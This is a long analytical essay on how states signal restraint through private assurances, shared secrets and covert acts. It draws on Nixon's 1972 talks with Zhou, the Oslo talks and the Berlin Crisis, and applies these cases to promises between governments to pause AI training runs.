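A promise to support a weaker state can inform an adversary because it changes what the weaker state does. *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* (Trager 2015) models a powerful third party that tells a protégé and the protégé's adversary whether it would join a war on the protégé's side. The protégé then makes a demand. A protégé that has been promised support demands more and will fight if the adversary refuses, so a third party that is unwilling to join the war has reason not to promise support.

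Trager's example is Taiwan. If the United States supported full independence, even privately, Taiwan might take steps that provoked a Chinese attack, and the United States would have to either fight China or abandon the island. China would therefore be right to take the private commitment seriously. For such a commitment to be credible, the third party's interests must be sufficiently aligned with its protégé's, and it must be strong enough that the protégé would risk a war. But it can't be so strong that the adversary would concede everything, because promising support would then be safe and every third party would do it.

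Refusing to support a protégé can serve as an assurance to its rival. The protégé becomes more cautious, and the third party gives up whatever the protégé might have won with its backing. But the assurance works only if the protégé hears the refusal. If the United States told China in confidence that it would not support independence while letting Taiwan believe the opposite, Taiwan would have no reason to change its behaviour, and the United States would have given up nothing. A government that promised its rival not to supply an ally's AI programme with chips would have the same problem. The rival would have more reason to believe the promise once it saw the ally looking for chips elsewhere or scaling back its plans. Such a promise can stay out of public view as long as someone besides the rival hears it and acts on it.

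The remaining mechanism, a diplomatic approach, resembles an assurance. A state tries to improve its relations with another power, or offers to renegotiate an alliance on terms less favourable to itself. Doing so leaves the state open to exploitation, so the other power infers that it has a pressing reason, typically that it is planning for a conflict with another state. For example, a government might offer to slow its AI programme to keep its rival neutral in a dispute with a third country. The offer could be sincere, but the rival would also learn that the government's reason for restraint might disappear when the dispute ended.

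### Whether such inferences last

Brian Rathbun, one of the reviewers in Maddux and colleagues, doubts that Trager's reasoning is as purely rational as it appears. He asks why a state should answer an excessive demand by breaking off talks or abandoning useful cooperation elsewhere. He thinks people do this because they are angry, and the mechanisms work because everyone knows it. Trager replies that a state which cannot accept a demand and expects a war may sensibly look for a protector or strike first, whatever its leaders feel. Similarly, a state that learned its rival was racing to develop AI would not need to be angry to speed up its own programme.

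Another reviewer, Marcus Holmes, raises an objection that is more serious for promises of restraint. Most of the intentions in Trager's examples concern the following days, weeks or months, and Holmes doubts that similar inferences would be as useful in a longer dispute, such as one over a nuclear programme. A promise to delay a training run for a year would have to survive changes in technology and possibly a change of government. What the government gave up by promising would be evidence of what it wanted at the time, and its rival would have to keep checking whether that had changed.

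Holmes also warns that a rival may not recognise a sacrifice. The Egyptian president Anwar Sadat visited Israel in 1977 to seek peace. His foreign minister resigned, and the Arab League expelled Egypt. Israeli defence officials still worried that the visit was a trick, and the Israeli leader Menachem Begin remained unconvinced that Sadat wanted peace. Sadat made his gesture in public and lost a great deal by it, so a rival may find it even easier to dismiss a loss that the sender only risks in private.

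Yoder argues that reassurance is systematically harder than showing resolve, partly because of shifts in power. A rising state has good reason to cooperate while others can still constrain it, so its cooperation reveals little about what it will do once it is stronger. Its threats don't have this problem, because it will be more willing to fight later. Cebul and colleagues thought that a powerful state's assurances are less believable, and Yoder's argument suggests the same is true of a state that is gaining power. In an AI race, both the leader and a challenger catching up quickly would have trouble convincing others that they would hold back for long.

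Yoder adds that the most prominent ways of reassuring a rival leave even an honest state more vulnerable. Honest states are therefore reluctant to use them, so a hostile state can more easily pass as an honest one being careful. The rival may also not know which issue a cooperative act concerns. A government could give up a type of AI model it did not need and present this as proof of its peaceful aims in general. A state making a threat has less reason to mislead others about its priorities, because it wants concessions on the issues it cares about most.

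### How hard it is to keep up a cooperative front

A rival can also learn from the absence of a visible hostile policy. Yoder and Spaniel argue that the precautions a state takes to hide such a policy make it less effective. If concealment weakens the policy enough, a hostile state may prefer to pursue it openly.

Suppose a secret training run would be worth 8 to an opportunist if secrecy did no harm, while an open run would be worth only 5 because its rival would respond. Secrecy prevents teams from sharing results. If this reduces the run's value by a quarter, the secret run is worth 6 and the opportunist conceals it, but if it reduces the value by half, the secret run is worth only 4 and the opportunist goes ahead openly. Suppose also that 40 of 100 governments are sincere, and that 45 of the 60 opportunists would lose half the value. The other 15 conceal their runs, so 55 governments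 appear to be pausing, of which 40, or 73 per cent, are sincere.

States must give up more to keep secrets when they are transparent, by which Yoder and Spaniel mean that they find it difficult to hide internal communications. If engineers change jobs often and journalists have contacts in the laboratories, a rival can learn something from the absence of reports of a secret run. It can learn much less from the same silence if a small, isolated team could do the work. Yoder and Spaniel illustrate their argument with Germany's attempt to reassure other powers during the crisis of July 1914, so how much secrecy would damage an AI programme remains an open question.

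The argument applies whether a state makes its promise publicly or privately, but breaking a public promise may be harder to hide. Engineers who have heard their president announce a pause know that an order to start training would break a promise, and some might refuse or tell a journalist. If the president had made the promise only to the rival's leader, the engineers would not know that they were helping to break it. The government would still have to hide the training run from foreign intelligence services, but it would probably have fewer potential whistleblowers.

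Public actions can also mislead a rival. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis 2026) defines a cover story as a public action that makes an audience less likely to think a secret action caused a success. In December 1960 President Eisenhower announced that he was ending all imports of sugar under Cuba's quota, and the next month his government broke off diplomatic relations. Meanwhile, the CIA was organising Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. It had privately concluded that the Soviet Union would offset American economic pressure, but outsiders could not be sure of this. If Castro had fallen, they might have believed the sanctions had brought him down.

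In the model, an audience of voters, legislators or foreign governments disapproves of covert action but does not always detect it. When detection is likely enough, leaders avoid covert action, and the audience attributes an unexplained success to luck. When detection is unlikely, the audience suspects covert action even without direct evidence. A leader who is acting covertly may then also take a public step she knows is ineffective, so that she can credit it for the success.

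A government that secretly broke a promised pause could face a similar problem if it suddenly produced a much better model. It might run a smaller research programme that its promise allowed, so that it could credit the improvement to that work. Where secrets are easy to keep, a rival should be cautious about treating either quiet or visible compliance as proof of restraint.

Joseph and Malis study audiences that reward or punish a leader for her methods, so applying their model to a rival's intelligence analysts is speculative. A cover story also requires the audience to be unsure whether the public action could have worked. A rival with experienced AI engineers might recognise that the smaller programme could not have produced the new AI model, although by then the government would already have that model.

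## How a shared secret can make a private assurance credible

A leader's private promise to a rival is a shared secret if the rival could hurt the leader politically by revealing it. Suppose most voters want their country to win the AI race, and the president secretly promises the rival to delay the next training run. If the rival made this public, the president might lose the next election.

Yarhi-Milo expects leaders to reassure an enemy secretly when they face significant opposition at home. That opposition also gives the enemy leverage over them. There is also an autonomous risk that an aide, a journalist or a third government may expose the talks, whatever the two leaders want. She argues that an enemy can infer benign intentions from a leader's willingness to take these risks.

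In Kurizaki's model, secrecy protects leaders from their publics, while in Yarhi-Milo's theory it leaves them vulnerable. The two ideas are compatible because the protection ends if the secret is revealed, and the rival is one of those who can reveal it.

### When exposure deters only opportunists

Some invented numbers illustrate how a shared secret could separate sincere leaders from opportunists. Suppose a leader loses 10 if his private promise is exposed, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it leaks whatever he does. If he breaks the promise, the rival has an 80 per cent chance of finding out, in which case it publishes the promise in revenge. A sincere leader gains 4 from being believed. An opportunist gains 6, because he also gets ahead while the rival holds back.

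Only a leak can expose a leader who keeps his promise, so his expected loss is 1. Out of 100 leaders who broke their promises, leaks would expose 10 and the rival would expose 72 of the other 90, so the expected loss from deceit is 8.2. The sincere leader makes the promise because his gain of 4 exceeds his expected loss of 1, but the opportunist does not, because his gain of 6 is less than 8.2. A rival that hears the promise can therefore be confident that the leader means it.

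The result depends on the numbers, as the table shows.

| Change to the illustration | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of deceit | Who makes the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8.2 | Sincere leaders only |
| Exposure costs only 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.41 | Both |
| The rival never detects betrayal | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Half of all promises leak | 5 | 9 | Neither |

The rival cannot use the promise to tell leaders who would keep it from leaders who would break it if both kinds make it. If neither kind makes it, the rival gets no assurance even from leaders who would have kept their word.

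More generally, let E be the leader's loss from exposure, l the chance of a leak, d the chance that the rival detects a betrayal and x the chance that it then publishes the promise. A leader who keeps the promise expects to lose lE, and one who breaks it expects to lose (l + (1 − l)dx)E. With the other numbers unchanged, only the sincere leader makes the promise if E is between about 7.3 and 40. Below that range the opportunist makes it too, and above it the risk of exposure deters even the sincere leader.

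Leaks alone would not separate honest leaders from dishonest ones. They threaten both equally, so an opportunist who gains more from being believed will run any risk that a sincere leader will. The difference between 1 and 8.2 comes entirely from what the rival does after a betrayal. Autonomous risk by itself distinguishes the two kinds of leader only if sincere leaders want the agreement more than opportunists do, or if betrayal makes a leak more likely, for instance by upsetting officials who know about the promise.

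Detection matters as much for a private assurance as for a public declaration. In the illustration, the rival must detect at least 56 per cent of betrayals to deter the opportunist. That rate is plausible for a promise to withdraw troops from an island, but much less so for a promise to delay a training run.

### What Nixon promised in Beijing

In February 1972 Richard Nixon visited the People's Republic of China, which the United States did not recognise. Washington still had diplomatic relations with Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan and kept troops on the island. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation between Richard Nixon and Zhou Enlai* (1972) records that on the afternoon of 22 February Nixon endorsed five principles that his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had already put to Zhou, the Chinese premier.

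Nixon said there was one China and Taiwan was part of it. If he could control his bureaucracy, American officials would stop calling the island's status undetermined. The United States would not support any movement for Taiwanese independence, and it would discourage Japan from supporting one or moving into Taiwan as American forces left. It would accept any peaceful settlement, would not back an attempt by Chiang to retake the mainland, and would seek normal relations with Beijing. Much of this was restraint, because Nixon was giving up policies the United States could have pursued.

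Nixon also promised to withdraw American troops from Taiwan. Two-thirds of them supported the war in Southeast Asia, and he said they would leave as that war ended. Two days later, he told Zhou that his goal was to remove the rest as well, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1972). He said he could not start withdrawing these before January 1973 and would need about four years.

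The United States conceded less in public than in private. After the trip, Kissinger told Taiwan's ambassador that the joint communiqué simply did not challenge the Chinese claim that Taiwan was part of China, according to the State Department's collection *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XVII*. Nixon had told Zhou outright that Taiwan was part of China. His handwritten notes, reported by the Los Angeles Times in *Nixon Played China Card in Vietnam War*, include the words "Won't support Taiwan independence". No president said this publicly until Bill Clinton in 1998, according to *Nixon's Trip to China* (Burr, 2003), an introduction to the declassified records.

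### Who could have used the secret against him

Nixon described his opponents to Zhou. He said that parts of the left wanted the trip to fail because they sympathised with the Soviet Union, that the right opposed any concession over Taiwan, and that others favoured India or Japan. He feared that these groups would combine to accuse him of having "sold Taiwan down the river", and that both candidates in that year's presidential election would then have to reassure the public about Taiwan.

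Some conservatives already suspected something. In 1972 an unnamed Republican senator told a reporter that "there must be some arrangements we are not aware of" (Taipei Times, 2023). But the opposition may have been weaker than Nixon claimed. The historian Nancy Bernkopf Tucker regards the story of how he and Kissinger outwitted Taiwan's American supporters as part truth and part fiction. A leader has reason to exaggerate his troubles at home, because they make his assurances seem braver and give him an excuse not to put them in writing. Nixon acknowledged that Zhou might find his account self-serving.

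Nixon also gave Zhou evidence that he was prepared to mislead Americans. He said he had to be able to tell Washington that he and Zhou had made no secret deals over Taiwan. If anyone asked whether he had agreed to withdraw all American forces, he would say "no". If China had published the conversation after such a denial, critics could have attacked him for lying as well as for the policy.

He was careful about how much he put at risk. He refused to promise to normalise relations within his second term, because that would leave him "at the mercy of the press" if reporters asked about it. He preferred to call the withdrawal a plan he had decided on for American reasons. This made exposure less dangerous, but it also made the promise vaguer and easier to abandon without obviously breaking it.

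Both governments worried about leaks. Nixon told Zhou that his State Department "leaks like a sieve" and that only the people at the table and Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, would see the full transcript. Secretary of State William Rogers would get an edited version. Even so, on 24 February Zhou reported that Japan's foreign minister had told the press about an American draft on Taiwan. The State Department draft did not contain Nixon's private assurances, but the episode showed how easily a third government could reveal something neither side wanted known.

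Secrecy also made it harder for Nixon to keep his word. Officials who did not know about the promise could break it by accident, for instance by repeating the old line that Taiwan's status was undetermined. Similarly, if a president secretly promised not to train an AI model above a certain size, a laboratory unaware of the promise might start planning a larger one, and the rival might mistake this for betrayal.

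### What the Chinese concluded

Zhou told Nixon that he considered Nixon's points on Taiwan important, and repeated several to make sure he had understood them. He asked whether the United States would keep Japanese forces off the island while American troops were there, and Nixon offered to try to keep them off even after those troops left. When Zhou suggested that Americans had helped Peng Meng-min, a leading supporter of Taiwanese independence, to escape from the island, Kissinger denied it and invited the Chinese to report any American support for the movement through their private channel, so that the White House could stop it. This gave Beijing a way to test the promise without publishing anything.

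Chinese leaders seem to have taken the assurances seriously. The Diplomat's *What Did Nixon Promise China About Taiwan* (2022) suggests that they read more into the communiqué than the text contained, because Nixon had all but promised them privately that patience would solve the Taiwan question after his re-election. Zhou hoped that both he and Kissinger would stay in office, remarking that there was little use in discussing something one day if somebody else took over the next. This suggests he thought the promise depended on particular people.

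The clearest inference on record about American intentions came from an action by Nixon's government. On 23 February Kissinger secretly briefed Marshal Ye Jianying, an influential military leader, on the Soviet forces along China's border. He gave the numbers of divisions, aircraft and missiles and said that even the intelligence officers who had prepared the material did not know about the meeting. According to Burr, Ye called the information "very useful" and an "important indication" that the United States was willing to improve relations. Sharing it was also a risk for Kissinger, because the United States was pursuing better relations with Moscow at the time.

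The records therefore establish three things the theory requires: Nixon gave assurances that he would not repeat in public, he believed that exposure would hurt him, and the Chinese knew it. But the records are American notes of conversations, so they are a poor guide to why the Chinese believed him. Zhou did not mention any leverage when he replied to Nixon about the withdrawal. Earlier in the same meeting, Zhou had assured Nixon that China "absolutely will not leak anything".

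Chinese leaders had other reasons to believe Nixon. Both countries feared the Soviet Union, and Nixon argued that a contract was only as good as the parties' will to keep it. He told Zhou that he was not asking for trust, because he had decided to withdraw out of American self-interest. China could also check some of what he said. Zhou cited the end of the US Seventh Fleet's patrols in the Taiwan Strait as one of the first signs of goodwill from Nixon's administration, and China could see whether American troops left the island. So its leaders might have believed much the same promises even if Nixon had faced no domestic opposition.

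The assurances also outlasted the presidency of Nixon, whom exposure would have hurt most and who resigned in 1974. According to *What is the Secret Agreement between the United States and China*, by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, read more than a thousand pages of transcripts and told Carter that Nixon had made a "secret pledge". In May 1978 Carter sent Brzezinski to Beijing to say that the United States would honour it, and seven months later he broke off relations with Taiwan. Congress and the public still did not know about the pledge. Carter may have felt bound by it, but he also wanted diplomatic relations with Beijing, so his decision does not show that fear of exposure made the United States keep its promise.

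### The secret talks in Norway

Yarhi-Milo's other case began in January 1993, when two Israeli academics met officials of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in Norway. Israel regarded the PLO as a terrorist organisation and had long refused to deal with it. Until that month, Israeli law had banned citizens from meeting PLO officials. Israel was meanwhile holding official talks in Washington with a separate Palestinian delegation.

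Israel and the PLO signed the Declaration of Principles secretly in Oslo in August and publicly in Washington on 13 September. Under the declaration, Israel was to withdraw from the Gaza Strip and the Jericho area, and Palestinians would govern themselves for an interim period of up to five years. It left the hardest questions, including Jerusalem, refugees and Israeli settlements, for later negotiations. *Making Peace with the PLO* reprints the declaration, the letters that accompanied it and excerpts from speeches at the secret ceremony. The PLO leader Yasser Arafat recognised Israel's right to exist in peace and renounced terrorism, and he told Norway's foreign minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, that he would call on Palestinians to reject violence. Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin recognised the PLO as the representative of the Palestinian people.

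Both leaders had opponents who would have attacked the talks. The right-wing Likud party and the settlers' movement objected to giving up territory and to dealing with Arafat. Israel's parliament approved the agreement in September by only 61 votes to 50, with eight abstentions, and in 1995 an Israeli opponent of the peace process murdered Rabin. On the Palestinian side, the Islamist movement Hamas and several factions within the PLO rejected the agreement. Early exposure of the talks would also have embarrassed Arafat in front of his own delegation in Washington, which did not know about them.

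At first Rabin could have dismissed the meetings as the private initiative of two professors, so exposure would have done him fairly little harm. In May, Israel sent Uri Savir, the most senior civil servant in its foreign ministry. Palestinian negotiators had wanted an official representative, and they saw his arrival as evidence that the Israeli government stood behind the talks. In the illustration's terms, Israel now had more to lose from exposure. But Savir also had the authority to negotiate, which is a simpler reason for the PLO to take him seriously.

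The documents prove what each side promised and show that the leaders were willing to sign in secret before telling their publics. They do not establish that Arafat believed Rabin because he could embarrass Rabin. The case also tests secret assurances only for the months up to the end of August. After that, voters, allies and armed opponents knew what each leader had promised, and anyone could try to hold him to it. Two governments could likewise settle the terms of an AI pause in private and then announce it, but the secret would stop restraining them once they announced it.

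### Whether covert acts can carry the same message

Governments also send messages through secret actions. In *Covert Communication*, Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017) ask whether observers can understand the intended message (its "intelligibility") and whether they have reason to believe it. The study focuses on Soviet and American interventions in the conflicts in Angola and Afghanistan, where each superpower covertly supplied weapons or other support. Using declassified documents, Carson and Yarhi-Milo find that both local partners and the rival superpower noticed this support and drew conclusions from it about the intervening state's resolve.

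They argue that states can understand each other because they share habits of interpreting covert activity. A government that steadily increases secret arms deliveries, for example, tells both its partners and its enemy that it intends to stay. Such acts are also believable because the government spends money and weapons it cannot recover, risks provoking the enemy to escalate in turn, and may suffer politically at home if people find out.

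O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, finds the argument persuasive but points out that open intervention usually involves more of all three costs and risks, so an enemy might see a covert operation as a sign of weakness. She counts 66 covert American attempts to change another country's regime during the Cold War and only six open ones. In some cases, open intervention was out of the question because it could have started a world war. In others, such as Guatemala in 1954, policymakers thought an invasion was more likely to succeed but did not think the stakes justified one. Carson and Yarhi-Milo address this kind of worry in their article, arguing that if everyone knows a leader cannot act openly, observers will compare covert action with diplomacy or doing nothing, and it will look resolute. O'Rourke asks how high the costs of open action must be before this comparison makes sense.

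Only part of this argument applies to a promise of restraint. A promise doesn't require the sender to ship weapons, so it may involve no expense, and it gives the rival no reason to escalate. A leader who secretly promises restraint still takes a risk at home, but this shows that he is more conciliatory than his domestic critics, whereas secretly sending weapons despite their opposition shows that he is more hawkish.

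O'Rourke also suggests that secrecy may reveal a leader's fear that an operation is unpopular, and so that he will back down once it is exposed. This is a serious concern for a promise of restraint, because a leader may be sincere and still lack the support to keep his promise, in which case exposure would end the policy. Nixon similarly warned Zhou that public statements might make it impossible for him to deliver. A rival therefore has to judge both whether the leader is sincere and whether he can deliver. The more opposition the leader faces, the stronger the evidence that he is sincere, but the less confident the rival can be that he is able to keep his promise.

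A government can state in a promise what it can only imply by shipping rifles. O'Rourke complains that the messages in the case studies sometimes amount to little more than a state's willingness to carry out the operation in question, and she asks how observers would know that a covert operation was a signal at all. A rival can easily recognize a promise made in person as a signal, but it has nothing to inspect until the time comes to keep the promise. Kissinger's briefing on Soviet forces was a secret act that supported a secret promise. A government promising to delay a training run could similarly give its rival confidential details of where its largest computers are and what they are running. Those details would help the rival detect a breach and give it something damaging to publish.

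### Whether a rival would carry out the threat

In the illustration, the rival publishes every betrayal it detects. If it published only half of them, the opportunist's loss from deceit would fall from 8.2 to 4.6, and he would make the promise. He stays silent only if the rival is ready to expose at least 69 per cent of the betrayals it detects.

A rival may have good reasons to keep quiet about a broken promise. Publishing the promise would reveal the rival's own part in the secret talks and perhaps the spies or satellites that detected the breach. It would also close a channel the rival might need again, and if the disclosure brought down the leader who made the promise, a more hostile one might take over.

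Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars* (2018) shows that rivals do keep each other's secrets, even in wartime. As Goddard (2020) explains in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, Carson argues that states intervene covertly, and ignore each other's covert interventions, to stop a limited war from growing. Publicity would encourage hawks on both sides to demand retaliation. By keeping quiet, a state also signals to its rival that it wants the war to stay limited.

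Carson's most striking example is the air war over Korea. Between 1950 and 1953, the Soviet Union covertly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 personnel to fly combat missions and operate anti-aircraft defences. According to Soviet records, they shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft. American intelligence quickly discovered their involvement, but the US government decided not to reveal it. The Soviet government likewise kept secret the missile trade that helped to end the Cuban crisis of 1962. In his roundtable review, John Schuessler reports that Carson's explanation correctly accounts for both the outcome and the process in 12 of the 16 interventions Carson studied.

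The United States did not expose Soviet pilots who were shooting at its own, and a government that detects a rival's secret training run might also stay silent, because publishing the evidence could lead its own legislators and generals to demand an all-out race. An opportunist who understood this would have less to fear from a shared secret. The cases differ, however, because the United States was concealing a Soviet intervention and had no broken promise to punish.

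The roundtable also includes reasons to think such silence has limits. Schuessler suspects that rivals collude when they care moderately about a conflict and could tolerate losing it, and he would not expect the same in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Jessica Weeks doubts that leaders put national security ahead of their own political survival as consistently as Carson's theory assumes. If she is right, a leader whose voters blame him for trusting the rival may defend himself by publishing the rival's broken promise. Carson answers that large-scale escalation would usually threaten a leader's hold on power too. A government that thought advanced AI would decide the balance of power might consider the stakes too high for silence, but by then it would probably care more about catching up than about embarrassing the other side.

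China's behaviour after 1972 offers a partial test. By October 1975 relations had soured, and the Chinese turned down Kissinger's offer of another intelligence briefing. Even so, Nixon's assurances stayed secret, and the full records came out only when American archives released them between 1999 and 2003. The test is only partial because China had other reasons to stay silent. Nixon had left office by 1975, so exposing him would have achieved little, and Beijing still wanted Washington to keep the promises. China also had something to hide. The Taipei Times describes Lin Biao as the leader of Mao's opposition and says he had fiercely opposed the United States and urged reconciliation with Moscow. Lin died in 1971, but other critics might have asked why Mao had accepted military secrets from the Americans while leaving the date of Taiwan's return open.

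A shared secret works only if the rival exposes leaders who break their promises and spares those who keep them. If the rival might publish an honest promise to damage a government it disliked, or threaten to publish it whenever it wanted another concession, a sincere leader would risk exposure even if he kept his word. In the illustration, he would stop making the promise if the chance of such a betrayal were more than about one in three. Nixon praised China's record of keeping confidences before he said anything about Taiwan, which suggests that he regarded China's discretion as a condition for speaking freely.

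An exposed opportunist may also have a defence. He can tell hawkish voters who object to the promise of restraint that he never meant to keep it and was only deceiving the enemy, with the finished AI model as proof. If this defence halved the damage when the rival exposed him, he would again lose only 4.6 by deceiving, and he would make the promise. A sincere leader whose promise leaked would have no such excuse. This is a serious weakness in the theory as applied to races, because the people best placed to punish a secret promise of restraint are often those who most want it broken.

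### When voters want restraint

The theory applies least well to leaders whose voters favour a pause. If the public would welcome a president's promise to delay a training run, the rival cannot hurt her by revealing it. The harm from exposure may fall to the 0.5 in the illustration, and both kinds of leader will then make the promise. Survey experiments have found that voters may still resent the secrecy itself, but a president can reduce that resentment by explaining that she was about to announce the agreement.

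Such voters might punish her for breaking the promise, so the rival could still threaten to tell them if she did. Suppose she loses nothing if a promise she has kept is leaked, loses 10 if a broken one is exposed, and the rival again exposes 80 per cent of betrayals. An honest leader then loses nothing and a deceitful one loses 8 on average, which separates the two at least as well as the original example. But this is an ordinary audience cost that the rival has to trigger, by proving that a private conversation took place and persuading people to believe a foreign government over their own president. She could make this unnecessary by promising publicly, and the rival should be suspicious if she refuses without a good reason.

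She might have such a reason if her opponents were abroad. In 1972 Nixon was also hiding his assurances from the government of Taiwan. Similarly, a president who promised to slow down AI development might fear the reaction of allies who relied on her country's technological lead. The rival could then threaten to tell those allies. How much that would frighten her depends on what they could do in response, and an ally with no other partner to rely on may be able to do very little.

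Shared secrets are also easier for some governments to offer than for others. Nixon told Zhou that the United States found confidences harder to keep than China did, and Zhou replied that he believed it. A leader who controls the press and has no organised opposition has less to fear from leaks or deliberate exposure, so his private assurances reveal less about his intentions. If a democracy and an autocracy exchanged secret promises to delay training runs, the democratic leader might give her rival a lot of leverage and get hardly any in return.

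## What archives show about private and public statements

Most statistical studies of threats record whether the target gave way. As Sartori points out in Maddux and colleagues, this leaves out how a message changes the other side's beliefs, which is what the theories try to explain. A government may give way for reasons unrelated to the message, or believe a threat and fight anyway. Declassified papers offer more direct evidence of these beliefs, because officials often recorded privately what they thought a speech or meeting meant.

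### Soviet threats over Berlin

*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min 2018) used such papers to compare the two channels during the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963. American, British and French forces held West Berlin, which lay more than 100 miles inside East Germany. In November 1958 Khrushchev publicly gave the three powers six months to leave and said he would then give East Germany control of the routes into the city. He withdrew this ultimatum the following spring but issued another at the Vienna meeting in June 1961. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall that August, and in October American and Soviet tanks faced each other 100 yards apart.

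Katagiri and Min expected private statements to have more influence than public ones. They argue that this is because officials are more likely to notice and understand private statements, not because such statements expose the sender to greater losses. Senior officials have far more to read than they can absorb. The US National Security Council explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin in only 13 of the 172 meetings it held between 1958 and November 1963. Governments also make many public statements for different audiences, so these can seem to contradict each other, while a private message has one intended reader.

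In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Nixon's administration put American forces on worldwide alert to show resolve to the Soviet Union. Many Soviet leaders concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. A rival could misread a public promise of restraint in the same way. If a president announced a pause in AI training shortly before an election, the rival's analysts might decide that the announcement was meant for voters.

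For private statements, Katagiri and Min used 3,977 State Department documents, mostly telegrams from the American embassies in Bonn and Moscow and the mission in West Berlin. For public statements, they used 10,715 translations of Soviet broadcasts and press releases, made by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, then part of the CIA. They used another 3,726 documents from White House files to determine what American officials believed. They also searched the New York Times for hostile actions and found 91 events in 1,601 articles.

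They then trained a computer model to recognise expressions of Soviet resolve:

1. They split the documents into passages of 300 words, removed common words such as "the" and reduced the rest to their stems, so that "talks" and "talking" counted as the same word.
2. People read between 500 and about 800 passages from each collection and marked those that showed Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin. A threat to cut off access to the city counted, as did a threat of armed conflict, whether explicit or implied.
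3. For each collection, a model called a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, learned which words distinguished the marked passages from the others.
4. The model gave every remaining passage a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that it expressed resolve.

Two sets of human codings agreed on 89 per cent of the State Department passages, 91 per cent of the broadcasts and 85 per cent of the White House passages. People were therefore least consistent when coding American beliefs, and the model had only their judgments to learn from.

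Scores varied more for public statements than for private ones. Among statements by high-ranking Soviet officials, the variance was 0.029 in public and 0.019 in private, according to the April 2018 draft by Katagiri and Min. Among statements from all sources, it was 0.038 in public and 0.033 in private. Both differences are statistically significant, and Katagiri and Min take them as evidence that public statements are noisier.

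The difference in focus between private and public statements may also come from how they were recorded. The broadcasting service recorded official statements in bulk, while American diplomats chose which remarks to put in a telegram. If they left out routine remarks, private statements would look more focused than they were. Public statements can also vary as a group even when each one is clear. Khrushchev's first ultimatum, for example, was public, and nobody in Washington had trouble understanding it.

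### What happened in the White House

For each week, Katagiri and Min counted the private threats, public threats, hostile actions and White House documents expressing concern about Soviet resolve. Their main model covers 300 weeks and accounts for the fact that concern tended to persist from one week to the next. In some versions they also controlled for American elections, other disputes between the superpowers and the change from Eisenhower to Kennedy.

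Each additional private threat from a high-ranking Soviet official was associated with about 0.08 more White House documents expressing concern in the same week. Because concern persisted, the estimated long-run increase was about 0.21 documents, or 8.4 per cent of the weekly average of 2.5. At that rate, about five private threats would produce one more document expressing concern. The table gives the long-run change in White House concern for each kind of signal.

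| Statements included | Private threat | Public threat | Hostile action |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranking officials, no controls | +8.4% | +1.8% | +14.9% |
| High-ranking officials, with controls | +5.4% | +2.8% | +11.6% |
| All sources, no controls | +2.6% | −1.1% | +16.5% |
| All sources, with controls | +1.6% | −0.6% | +11.9% |

These figures also come from the April 2018 draft. The article appeared online in the American Political Science Review that November, and its abstract gives the same ranking, with actions first, private statements second and public statements last. In an account for the Midwest Political Science Association, Min contrasts this with most research on costly signals, which would predict that public statements come first and private ones last.

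The evidence for putting private threats above public ones is weaker than the ranking suggests. For high-ranking officials, the model without controls gives coefficients of 0.116 for private threats (standard error 0.027) and 0.024 for public threats (standard error 0.067). Only the private effect is clearly different from zero, but the public estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as the private one. Comparing the two requires estimating the uncertainty in the difference between them.

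| Statements included | Private coefficient | Public coefficient | Gap, with 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranking officials, no controls | 0.116 | 0.024 | 0.092 ± 0.142 |
| High-ranking officials, with controls | 0.092 | 0.048 | 0.044 ± 0.144 |
| All sources, no controls | 0.040 | −0.017 | 0.057 ± 0.046 |
| All sources, with controls | 0.033 | −0.011 | 0.044 ± 0.054 |

The margins are calculated from the published standard errors, assuming that the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. If private and public threats tended to increase in the same weeks, the true margins are probably wider, because the effects are then harder to separate. Even if the errors are unrelated, the gap is distinguishable from zero only in the version that includes all sources and no controls. Katagiri and Min prefer the statements by high-ranking officials, because policymakers would most plausibly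 have noticed those.

The same calculation casts doubt on the gap between actions and private threats. Without controls, the gap for high-ranking officials is 0.089, which is smaller than the margin of error of 0.140. The data therefore support a more modest conclusion, that private threats were associated with greater concern in the White House. This still counts against the view that officials ignore private statements altogether.

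### What a count of documents measures

The number of documents in which officials express worry is an imperfect measure of how worried they were. When Khrushchev made a threat privately, officials had to write a record of the conversation, a covering note and perhaps a draft reply, all of which may have ended up in White House files. They could read about a public threat in the newspaper without writing anything. A private message could therefore generate more documents than a speech even if both caused the same alarm.

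Some of these documents may also report a threat without judging its credibility. Katagiri and Min quote a private conversation from August 1961 in which Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would go to war if the Western allies tried to force their way into West Berlin. The passage does not record whether anyone believed him. In the same passage, he said it would be ridiculous for 200 million people to die over two million Berliners, which a reader might take as a hint of restraint.

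The telegrams have a similar weakness, because they contain embassy news as well as Soviet statements. In August 1962, East German border guards shot Peter Fechter as he tried to escape over the Wall. The measure of private threats rose enormously, and Katagiri and Min attribute the rise to the anxiety his death caused in West Berlin. If they are right, the measure partly reflects American diplomats' worries. Limiting it to statements by high-ranking Soviet officials reduces this problem.

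Cause and effect are also difficult to separate. A tense week may produce both more threats and more memos expressing worry. A worried White House may also ask its diplomats to sound out Soviet officials, which produces more telegrams. Katagiri and Min found largely similar results when they compared White House documents with the previous week's signals. This makes it less likely that White House worry prompted the telegrams, but a crisis that built up over several weeks could still produce the same pattern.

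Most of the actions in the data took little effort. Of the 91 hostile events, 81 were cases in which military convoys or transports were held up. A superpower can easily detain a convoy on a motorway, so the result does not show that American officials responded to how much the Soviet Union had sacrificed. They may have given more attention to events than to words. (The draft's abstract refers to "costly actions", while the published one refers to "material actions".) A government that keeps a promise to delay an AI training run produces no visible event. To benefit from this tendency, it would have to do something officials in the other state could see, such as admitting inspectors to a data centre.

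### Why the Berlin results may not apply to promises

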